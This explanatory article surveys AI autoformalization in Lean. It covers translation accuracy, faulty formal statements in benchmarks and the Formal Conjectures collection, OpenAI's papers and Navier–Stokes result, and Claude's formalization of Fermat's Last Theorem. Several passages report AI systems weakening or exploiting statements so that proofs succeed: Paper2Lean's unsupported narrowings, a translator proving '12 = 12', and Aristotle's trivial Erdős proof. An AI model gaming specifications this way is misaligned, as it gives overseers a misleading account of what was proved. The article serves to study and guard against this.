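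This review is weaker evidence than a human review, because Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work and the same procedure had missed about one in six errors on translations that people had marked. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the textbooks may have been in both models' training data. But GPT-5.2 certainly made some mistakes, because in nine cases it gave different grades to the two models' translations of the same statement, although Lean proved the translations equivalent.

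As translators improve, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are justified. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct translations and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of incorrect ones. If 300 out of 1,000 translations are incorrect, it rejects 270 of those and 70 correct ones, so 79 per cent of its rejections are justified. If only 10 are incorrect, it rejects 9 of those and 99 correct ones, so 8 per cent of its rejections are justified.

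Accuracy also depends on the level of the mathematics. Human checkers judged 86.1 per cent of ReForm's translations correct on miniF2F, which is largely competition problems, and 69.4 per cent on ProofNet. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on statements from 103 graduate textbooks. The best, an 8-billion-parameter ReForm model, got 9.8 per cent right.

Some of that drop comes from the test material, which Patel and colleagues extracted automatically. One item asks for two matrices "for the linear homogeneous system in Example 5.1.11", which nobody could translate without the example. Their judge, a version of CriticLean, agreed with human labels on only 75 per cent of graduate-level statements. They tested only models whose weights are public, so their results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do.

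Machine translation can work well on research papers. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 papers on mathematical optimization, including their proofs, into Lean. Four experts in the field compared the 494 formal statements with the papers and judged 473 of them faithful.

| Material | System | Who judged | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | *ReForm* | people | 86.1% |
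| ProofNet, undergraduate exercises | *ReForm* | people | 69.4% |
| 227 textbook statements, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with tools | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% |
| The same 227 statements | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.2 | 83% each |
| Graduate textbooks, Patel and colleagues | ReForm, 8 billion parameters | CriticLean | 9.8% |
| 20 optimization papers, with proofs | *Paper2Lean* | four experts | 95.7% |

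### Missing definitions

If Mathlib doesn't define an object, the translator has to write the definition before stating a theorem about the object. In Patel and colleagues' tests, the best model correctly translated 27.9 per cent of the definitions already in Mathlib and 16.8 per cent of the others. It may have memorized some of the first group in training. On 700 items with the longest chains of prerequisites, mostly from fields such as algebraic geometry, no model got more than 2.6 per cent right.

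Even when a definition exists, the translator has to know which one the author is using. Poiroux and colleagues collected 619 statements from six research projects with blueprints. Given only the English sentence, GPT-4o matched the project's own Lean version 1.5 per cent of the time. Adding the earlier definitions and theorems from the same Lean file to its input raised the rate to 24.6 per cent. Both figures are too low, because the equivalence test misses about half of all correct translations.

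Textbooks state some conventions once and rely on them for hundreds of pages. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that, by its textbook's convention, applies to both real and complex vector spaces. The theorem's statement doesn't mention this, and the translation covered only the complex case.

When a model writes a theorem's statement as well as its proof, its definitions become part of what the theorem says, so a wrong definition can change the theorem's meaning. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Meta's researchers built from 24 advanced texts, avoids this problem. Experts wrote all 341 target statements and the definitions needed to state them, so AI models only had to supply the proofs. GPT-6 Astra proved 281 of the statements, and 73 per cent of its solutions introduced new definitions.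 Those definitions could be clumsy or odd without doing any harm, because the comparator confirmed that each solution proved the experts' statement.

### When a proof has to follow

Some translation errors come to light if the system must also prove what it has translated. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (on the real line, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. A faithful version says that if the set K is nonempty, it contains a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. A bad translation that omits "nonempty" compiles, but it is false for the empty set, so every attempt to prove it fails and somebody will look for the reason. Attempting a proof would expose the error in the matrix theorem in the same way.

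Another bad translation swaps the order of the quantifiers, so that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, since x can be y, and a prover finishes it at once. Attempting a proof therefore exposes statements that are too strong, but not those that are too weak.

A system may also weaken a statement to finish its proof. Paper2Lean can revise statements while it works on the proofs. The experts accepted a revision if it restored an assumption that the paper made elsewhere, and counted it as an error if it narrowed the claim without support. Lean accepted complete proofs of all 21 unfaithful statements. The papers averaged about 25 statements each, so if the errors were spread at random, only about a third of the papers would be free of them.

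Translating whole proofs reduces how much people have to read. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes formal versions of the main theorems of seven research papers, reviewers check the theorems each paper exports and the cited results it assumes. Lean checks everything in between, including steps the written proof left out. But the reviewers still have to read those theorems closely. *AIProver* (2026) accordingly scores its system's translations at −1 point if the statement is wrong, however good the proofs are, and at half a point if the statement is right but the proof is unfinished.

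Translators are least reliable when the original is wrong. In a test described in *FaithformBench* (2026), researchers changed "2 × 54 = 108" in a worked solution to "2 × 54 = 118", and one translator wrote a theorem with 108. In another problem they changed a length from 13 to 12, and GPT-5.2 dropped the geometry and proved that 12 = 12. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks each step of a student's proof in Lean. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, often by repairing a small slip such as a forgotten transpose. In those cases the kernel accepted a step that the student hadn't written.

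## How do we know that a formal statement says what was meant?

Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem compiles in Lean but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. Adding two conditions corrects it. He thinks people who hear that Lean has checked a theorem should first ask whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and he uses this example to introduce that question on his Xena blog.

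```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

There is no need to exclude c = 0, since two positive numbers can't add up to 0.

People would soon notice Buzzard's mistake, because the statement claims too much for any proof of it to compile. Other mistakes are harder to notice because they produce statements that people can prove.

| Version | How it differs from Fermat's theorem | Is there a proof? |
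|---|---|---|
| a, b and c may be 0 | claims too much | no, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ |
| a and b are positive, and n is a multiple of 4 | claims too little | yes, Fermat's own argument for n = 4 is enough |
| a and b are positive, n is at least 3, and c ≤ a | claims almost nothing | yes, in a line or two, since cⁿ ≤ aⁿ < aⁿ + bⁿ |
| a and b are positive, and n is both at least 3 and below 3 | the conditions contradict each other | yes, and the same proof works for any other conclusion |

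Dropping a condition makes a statement stronger, while adding a condition or dropping part of the conclusion makes it weaker. As with machine translations, a failed proof attempt usually exposes a statement that is too strong. If the statement is too weak, the proof may succeed and the author may announce a theorem other than the one intended.

Dropping a condition can also be harmless. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) discusses a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise asks for a subspace U that has only 0 in common with the null space of T (the vectors T sends to 0) and has the same image under T as V. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional" and is a true, slightly more general theorem, because in any vector space you can extend a basis of the null space to a basis of V, and the added vectors span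 a suitable U. The paper calls the omitted condition essential, which shows that even people who audit statements can misjudge them.

A formal statement of an open conjecture can also mislead people if it is too strong. Nobody expects a quick proof, so failed attempts don't raise suspicion. If a system proves the negation, it can appear to have refuted the conjecture when it has only refuted a bad translation.

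### Trouble with zero

Lean's conventions that 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers and that 1/0 is 0 can make a statement too strong or too weak. In Lean it is false that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers, because (2 − 5) + 5 is 5. Claims that something exists, on the other hand, can become provable:

```
example : ∃ n : ℕ, n ^ 2 - 10 = 0 := ⟨3, by norm_num⟩
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
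```

Both claims are false in ordinary mathematics, because 10 isn't a perfect square and no number has 0 as its reciprocal. But in Lean, 3² − 10 and 1/0 both equal 0.

Definitions go wrong in the same way. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of research problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains, and gives examples of mistakes that contributors have fixed. One was in the definition of a group of polynomial growth. Given a finite set of generators, a group has polynomial growth if the number of elements you can reach in at most n steps is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d and every n ≥ 1. For the integers, with steps of +1 and −1, this number is 2n + 1, so they should qualify. But the Lean definition also required the bound to hold at n = 0, where the number is 1 and C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. When d = 0 the bound is a constant, so only finite groups met the definition.

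An early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, included a problem with contradictory conditions. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it described N as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But 0 is a smaller number, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps, so no N could meet the condition and a prover could derive anything from it.

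Several mistakes can also occur in one statement. One problem in ProverBench, DeepSeek's benchmark, is to show that the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The source had already swapped x and u in this formula. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the formula should start with u + x√3. The Lean version also omitted the condition u = y − 2x, so u could be any integer, and it required the formula to hold for every n instead of for some n. With x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the formula reduces to 0 = 1.

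### What audits have found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks that developers use to compare provers, including miniF2F and ProofNet. The checks produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, counting each released variant separately. Most warnings only mark something for a person to inspect, such as a division where the checker couldn't show that the divisor isn't 0. In 398 cases, the checker also proved mechanically that something was wrong. Half of these, 199, were axioms in ProverBench, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything. In another 79, the checker found a counterexample to the theorem.

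The largest of the five benchmarks is FormalMATH, with 5,560 problems. Its paper reports that several language models checked each translation and provers tried to disprove it, which eliminated more than a quarter of the translations before people reviewed the rest. The 2026 audit still found counterexamples to 55 of the theorems.

Faulty problems can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 7-billion-parameter version then solved three of them and a Kimina-Prover model solved two, both up from none. Many of the faults in ProofNet had made problems too easy, and provers scored lower on the corrected version. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can give a plausible overall score that is a poor measure of a prover's ability.

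*Formal Conjectures* counts 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems, and 291 corrected mistakes.

| Cause of the mistake | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translator misrepresented the text | 140 | A missing condition made the statement disprovable |
| The translator misunderstood Lean's types or operations | 103 | A polynomial "with odd coefficients" needed odd ones beyond its degree too, where they are all 0 |
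| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 | A question was meant only for large N |
| Someone had copied the problem wrongly in the literature | 15 | "Equal to" replaced "at most" |
| Lean read the notation differently | 9 | A misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside a limit |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 | Erdős problem 728, below |

Translators made 252 of these mistakes (87 per cent) while working from a clear source. To see how many remained, the maintainers examined 100 statements drawn at random from everything except the open problems, and found 14 unfaithful ones. Four were impossible to prove, three claimed too little, and seven differed in ways that left the problem at least as hard. The maintainers treat 14 per cent as a lower bound. The rate for open problems could be higher, because 43 of the 100 were tests and basic facts about definitions, and nearly all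 such statements in the collection already have proofs.

### Erdős problems that became too easy

Almost half of the collection comes from a website where Thomas Bloom catalogs problems posed by Paul Erdős. Problem 728 is about factorials. Given positive constants ε and C, it asks for natural numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn, such that

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

and a + b is larger than n + C log n. In this wording the answer is trivially yes whenever ε is below 1. Take a = b = n for a large n. Both sides are then n! · n!, and 2n is larger than n + C log n. The corrected Lean version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for a second constant C′, which rules this out for large n. A perfect translation would have been just as useless as a bad one here, because the fault was in the source.

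Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's Aristotle to prove the version of Erdős problem 124 in Google DeepMind's collection. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until it had found a trivial proof. The collection's maintainers say that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Both accounts could be right if the informal wording was also weaker than Erdős had intended. Alexeev's work with Aristotle also revealed a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a condition in problem 480 that required m, instead of n, to be nonzero.

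Formalizing a problem can improve its original statement, as happened with Problem 978. The original asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to state the question in Lean led to three added conditions: k is greater than 3, k is not a power of two, and no prime's (k − 2)th power divides every value of f.

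The maintainers regularly have AlphaProof try to prove and disprove every statement in the collection. Most of the successes they examine come from faulty statements, so a sudden proof of an open problem is a reason to reread its formal statement before accepting that the problem is solved.

### Definitions that few people have read

Checking a statement takes little time when Mathlib, whose definitions human experts review, contains everything it needs. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function is zero, and Mathlib states it in a few lines. Its definition `RiemannHypothesis` takes any complex number s at which `riemannZeta` is zero. If s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then its real part has to be 1/2. The function has no value at s = 1, but Lean has to assign one, and excluding that point keeps the assigned value from affecting the statement.

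A reader who trusts the kernel can check that `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function by reading two Mathlib theorems instead of its definition. The first is that it equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and the second is that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1.

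A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, is much harder to check. The conjecture concerns which topological features of certain spaces come from shapes defined by polynomial equations. Xena reports that a proposed Lean statement needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which lacks, for example, the cycle class map that connects those shapes to the topology. A proof of this statement would prove the Hodge conjecture only if those lines are right.

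The classification of finite simple groups has a proof, but its definitions are also new. Simple groups are the ones that cannot be broken down into smaller groups. The classification states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. According to van Doorn (2019), *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, mathematicians discovered the last two sporadic groups in 1976, announced in 2004 that the classification was complete, and filled a minor gap in 2008.

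By November 2026, Axiom Math's system had proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, using the statement in Tau Ceti. That statement imports more than 250,000 lines, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have. Buzzard knows of nobody who has carefully checked these definitions, so he considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

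Proving a theorem can give evidence that its definitions are correct. For example, every prime number below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7. If someone writes 9 instead of 7 in that list, the theorem becomes false and nobody can prove it. Similarly, if one wrong sign in a definition turned a sporadic group into some other group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list and the classification of finite simple groups would be false. Accidental errors would usually have this effect, so a completed proof is good evidence that the definitions contain few of them.

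But if someone adds 9 to the list and keeps 7, the theorem is still true and the proof still works. If someone replaces the list with "any natural number", the proof takes one line. So a proof that every finite simple group is on the list doesn't exclude wrong entries or a family defined too broadly. This matters when an AI system writes the definitions as well as the proof, because a broader definition makes its task easier. To rule out these errors, somebody also has to prove that everything on the list is a simple group.

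For the sporadic groups, readers could have even less to check. In a 2024 discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Carneiro recalled that some logicians had suggested defining a sporadic group as the simple group with a certain number of elements. He called such definitions true but unhelpful because they are no use in proofs. But the orders could still be used to check other definitions. Each sporadic group is known to be the only simple group of its order, so a Lean proof that each of the 26 defined groups is simple and has the published order would let a reader check 26 numbers instead of the definitions.

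No such evidence exists yet for the Hodge statement, because nobody has proved it. Other theorems that use the same definitions could provide some. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom Math has formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, turning about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. The company's chief executive, Carina Hong, said she wanted the definitions "to not fight with each other". As in Tau Ceti, many theorems that fit together would be evidence that the definitions are right. But AI agents wrote both the definitions and the theorems' statements, so both could contain the same misunderstanding.

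### What OpenAI's 722 papers came with

Buzzard says that about 45 per cent of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but he also counts 290 theorems that have it. In around 38 of the 290, or 13 per cent, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published some formalizations unfinished.

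Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. The theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture. OpenAI prepared the file as part of a set for the comparator. A successful run would show that the corollary holds, but someone who heard only that the paper had passed could easily conclude that the conjecture had been proved.

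Authors can make this kind of misunderstanding less likely by listing what they have formalized. OpenAI did so in an earlier release in August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that the release came with a file listing twelve main results, with the exact name, location and axioms of each Lean theorem. Anyone checking the translation therefore had twelve statements to read.

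OpenAI has retracted three of the October papers because of the same sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. Three retractions among roughly 430 papers is a rate of 0.7 per cent. At that rate, one would expect about two among the 290, and there could easily be none by chance. Because the three retractions share one error, they also hardly count as separate cases.

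### Does a proof about a forced fluid answer the question?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Another of the Clay Institute's problems is whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or the speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that solutions can break down, along with a Lean formalization.

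Charles Fefferman's official description gives four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always moves smoothly. Under statements C and D, the motion breaks down for some smooth starting motion and some smooth outside force. A and C are about a fluid that fills all of space, and B and D are about one whose motion repeats at regular intervals in space. OpenAI's system proved C and D for a fluid that starts at rest.

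Statements A and C could both be true, because a fluid left to itself might always move smoothly even though a carefully chosen force can make it break down. A breakdown without any force would refute A and also prove C, since a force of zero is smooth. C is therefore the easier way to reach a negative answer, and OpenAI's proof leaves open what happens when no force acts. For the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, OpenAI says its agents found a breakdown without a force.

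The force must be smooth to rule out a trivial solution, in which an infinite force simply pushes the fluid to infinite speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy behind the result, but that their forces weren't smooth enough to meet the prize criteria. Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", which is strong evidence that C and D count.

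Other descriptions were less precise about the force. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, tells general readers that the question is whether physically meaningful solutions always exist. Many people who know the question in that form would expect an answer about a fluid with no external force acting on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says that the published result was narrower than the announced one. Scientific American calls forcing the "often-ignored piece of the Clay problem".

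There is less doubt about whether the Lean theorem says the same as C and D. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* report that OpenAI used the statement from their collection and changed only its imports, labels, namespace and notation. The people who wrote the statement were therefore not the ones trying to prove it, and most of them work for a competitor. The collection also supplied the statements for two other 2026 results: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about polynomial maps, and a solution to the Hopf problem, about the six-dimensional sphere. The statements still depend on the collection's reviewers, who have missed mistakes elsewhere.

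Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians are still debating whether the proof answers the original question. In the interview, de Moura says that members of the Lean community have checked the proof, which runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, with checkers they built themselves. He attributes the remaining distrust mainly to ethical complaints about AI companies. Those complaints may explain much of the hostility, but checking the proof again can't settle whether a result about a forced fluid is the answer people wanted. The Clay Institute may never have to rule on that question, because OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

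### Who does the checking

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a wrong formal statement "specification risk" and leave it to the human user. Users can reduce the risk by settling the statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can change it to fit the proof. Hales proposed a version of this on the Lean community's chat server in 2019: people would write the statement of the classification in Lean, without proofs, and stake their reputations on its correctness. Van Doorn described such a statement in a talk that year. It needed 14 pieces of data just for the families known as groups of Lie type. In 2024 Commelin suggested moving that work to Lean 4, and said that people should write the statement by hand even if AI systems did the proofs. If somebody finished the statement, they could try to prove that its groups are the same as Tau Ceti's, and a disagreement would expose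 an error in one of them.

At least one person who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics has to review each contribution to Google DeepMind's collection. Before its release in May 2025, Buzzard, Commelin, Nash, van Doorn and others also audited the general setup and the first problems. Contributors now write most new statements with AI tools, and reviewers use language models to compare the statements with their sources. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 caught 91 per cent of the known faults, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right, so people had to separate the real faults from the false alarms.

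Contributors also write tests for new definitions. The collection has 2,144 test statements and 608 basic facts about its definitions, and 98 per cent of both kinds have proofs. A test that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the faulty definition at once. Mathematicians are good at suggesting such tests because they know which examples a definition should include, and AI systems can usually prove them.

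A few rules prevent common mistakes in formal statements. If a problem asks for a number, the author should specify the number's type in advance. In Lean, 1/2 × 2 is 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, where 1/2 rounds down to 0, so a solver who could choose the type could change the answer. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off a Lean feature that silently creates a new variable when someone mistypes a name. They also recommend stating unsolved problems with the command `proof_wanted`, because later proofs can cite a statement that uses `sorry`.

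Benchmark organizers can reduce how much people must read to check a formal statement by choosing problems that need few new definitions. Lean's leaderboard for formalization, lean-eval, favors problems that people can state with Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page or so of their own. If a proof was checked with Comparator, a reader can start with the trusted file that states the theorem.

When reviewers find that the source is at fault, they report it. Bloom regularly rewords problems on the Erdős website in response. In Tau Ceti, people can raise an issue about a definition, but according to the library's Reservoir page, they should leave the repair and its review to AI systems.

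These checks need people with the right expertise and enough time, and many of OpenAI's October papers haven't been checked this way. Buzzard says he has no reason to think that any of those papers would fail the checks. Nothing prevents anyone from doing them, but as of 12 November nobody had done so systematically.

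## What did people contribute when Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem?

Claude took eleven days in August 2026 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In that time people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities. Others had done far more beforehand. They had proved the theorem, explained the proof in print, built Mathlib, written two formalizations that Claude could borrow from, and designed a platform that kept dozens of AI agents working on one plan. Almost all public information about the run comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude, although Buzzard has since checked the finished proof.

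### Why the first attempts failed

Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and leads a research group at Columbia University, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, Peng's lab at Columbia, reports that they also duplicated work. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, far less than a proof of this size, so it needs a reliable record of which lemmas exist and which are still open. About 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

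The team then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform for collaborative formalization that Peng had built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. This was probably the most important human decision in the project, and it involved no number theory. It's hard to say how much of the success the platform explains, though. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls the platform the only thing that changed between failure and success, but the successful run also used a new harness (the software that runs the agents and gives them tools), and Anthropic's account leaves open whether the model was the same.

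### How Prove2Me divides the work

In most large Lean projects, contributors replace each `sorry` in a shared set of files with a proof. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why this breaks down with many agents. When an agent edits a file, Lean recompiles everything that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Agents working on the same files also get in each other's way.

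Prove2Me therefore keeps statements and proofs in separate files. Each theorem has a card with a formal statement, the definitions it imports and a description in ordinary language. Nobody can change a statement after publishing it. A proof may import other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet, and it compiles against their statements alone. The platform records these imports as a graph like a blueprint's, except that agents can add new nodes at any time.

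Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture. In its geometric form, the theorem says that if you choose more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbors. If you choose three corners of a square, one of them is next to both of the others. Huang's proof uses a matrix with a row and a column for each corner, and its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain vectors. One card states that half of these eigenvalues equal √n. A general theorem on a second card then implies that if you keep only the rows and columns of the chosen corners, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is still at least √n. A third card states that this eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of chosen neighbors that any chosen corner has, which completes the proof. An agent can prove any one of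 the cards without downloading the rest, and when agents have proved them all, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

Agents can search the card descriptions and are instructed to look for an existing card before adding one. They can also submit disproofs. In the sensitivity project, one agent built on a card that another agent then disproved. The first agent replaced the card with a version that added the missing boundary condition, and the proof succeeded.

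Whoever starts a project on Prove2Me usually chooses the goal, its definitions and the main lemmas, and has to confirm each statement individually. Agents add everything else without human review. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people supplied only the goal, and Claude's agents wrote the definitions and lemmas as well. This was reasonable because the theorem's statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a badly defined intermediate object couldn't change its meaning, as it could for the classification of finite simple groups.

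### From 7 to 17 August

The proof that Claude formalized works by contradiction. It assumes that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for positive whole numbers a, b and c and a prime p of at least 5, and uses that solution to construct an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve. Wiles, with help from Taylor, proved that curves of this kind are modular, which means they correspond to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Kenneth Ribet had already shown that if the Frey curve is modular, there must be a modular form of a type that doesn't exist, so there can be no solution. The argument also needs a theorem by Barry Mazur about the Frey curve and another by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell that Wiles's argument starts from.

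The table follows the timeline in the technical note that Anthropic published with the proof. Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| 7 August | The run starts in the early hours, and agents prove that the special primes in Taylor and Wiles's argument exist |
| 8 August | About 2,100 theorems proved |
| 11 August | The part of Mazur's work that the proof needs |
| 12 August | More than 10,000 theorems proved |
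| 14 August | The central step of Ribet's argument |
| 17 August, 11:05 am | The case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem that the proof needs |
| 17 August, 10:00 pm | The last open statement, which completes the proof |

The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of 11 August, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. Other agents had estimated that another step would take weeks, but on 16 August one agent completed it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

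Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. This review could miss errors. On the last morning, an agent approved a false lemma because it had argued for one case without calculating it. A second agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before any agent had started on a proof.

That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent found that it had approved another false statement. It had assumed that two maps are equal if their values agree after being multiplied by a number r. This fails for the points of an elliptic curve, as it does on a clock, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. Another agent had objected, and the first decided to post a correction. Like a false lemma in a blueprint, a card with a false statement couldn't have made the final theorem false, but it could have wasted all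 the work that relied on it.

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. They ran on an internal general-purpose model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion output tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem and 570 per line of code that isn't boilerplate. A line of Lean rarely needs more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the output probably went into planning, review and abandoned attempts.

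### An inventory of the human input

| Input | What it gave the run |
|---|---|
| The goal | One line of Lean |
| Remarks during the run | Priorities and encouragement |
| Published mathematics | The whole argument, mainly as Darmon, Diamond and Taylor explained it in 1995 |
| Mathlib | The definitions and theorems on which the proof builds |
| Buzzard's project at Imperial College London | The opening steps, from its blueprint, and some of its Lean files |
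| flt-regular, a formal proof of the theorem for certain exponents | Further Lean files |
| Prove2Me and the harness | The shared graph, the search tool and the division of work |

Anthropic quotes two of the remarks. Peng told the agents that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and asked them to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The Jacobian is an object constructed from a curve, and Mathlib didn't have it in the form the proof needed. Recognizing that this was urgent requires knowing the proof fairly well, so the first remark did contain some mathematical judgment, although the agents would probably have reached the same conclusion eventually. A human reviewer also pointed out which of Mazur's two arguments the agents had followed, but they had already finished that part.

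The published mathematics mattered much more. Claude didn't have to find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because Wiles and Taylor had found one and others had simplified it. Claude also seems to have known this literature well from training. In one passage Anthropic published, an agent tries to remember why the prime 5 needs special care in the work of Wiles and Taylor. It recalls proposition numbers, is unsure of several, and works out the reason itself.

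Claude still had to supply a great deal that the exposition leaves out. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's text is 154 pages long, which gives

10.5 million ÷ 154 ≈ 68,000 formal lines per page,

leaving out the boilerplate. The odd order theorem took about 600 per page with all its libraries. Part of the difference is repetition, but the text also cites deep theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others without proving them, and Claude had to formalize proofs of the cases it needed.

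The finished proof has more than 60,000 files, and Claude adapted 106 of them from code that people had written for Buzzard's project and flt-regular. Some of these files were for the modularity argument at the center of Wiles's proof, so the count understates their value. Mathlib was even more important, because without it a team would have had to start with the definition of a group.

### Two formal proofs of one theorem

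Buzzard's project, which follows a more modern proof, can for now assume any theorem published before 1990, including Mazur's theorem on elliptic curves. Claude's proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. But it proves the deep theorems only in the special cases it needs, and its documentation warns against citing them as formalizations of the general results. Contributors to Buzzard's project write general versions for other mathematicians to use, and people review each change.

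About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the two projects and published parts of its answer. Claude described its proof as complete but unreadable as mathematics. By its count, two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Prove2Me probably contributed to this repetition, because agents that prove each card separately can't easily share the small lemmas inside their proofs. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of these figures, but they are more believable because they are unflattering to the company.

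In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and noted that the formalization completed Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems, which people had used for 20 years to measure progress in the field. He didn't think people would learn much about number theory from the result. According to The Next Web, he had already put the odds that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9 per cent, and he wrote that the formal version "adds nothing" to the early literature. He was much more impressed by what it showed about formalization. If AI agents can now work through thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, he expects people to start formalizing new research as it appears.

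The Next Web also reports that Buzzard plans to continue. His grant commits him to contributing basic number theory to Mathlib and producing a document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document.

### Checking 13 million lines

When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, a person on the team asked in the chat whether all of it was now formalized. An agent replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Prove2Me checks cards one at a time, against the statements of the cards they import. If the proof of card A imported card B and the proof of B imported A, both would compile, but neither would be established.

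The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform. A day later they built them as a single Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond the three standard ones, and it derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's. Anthropic then ran the comparator, which replayed the proof through Lean's kernel, and a version of nanoda with small changes to make it faster. Both accepted the proof.

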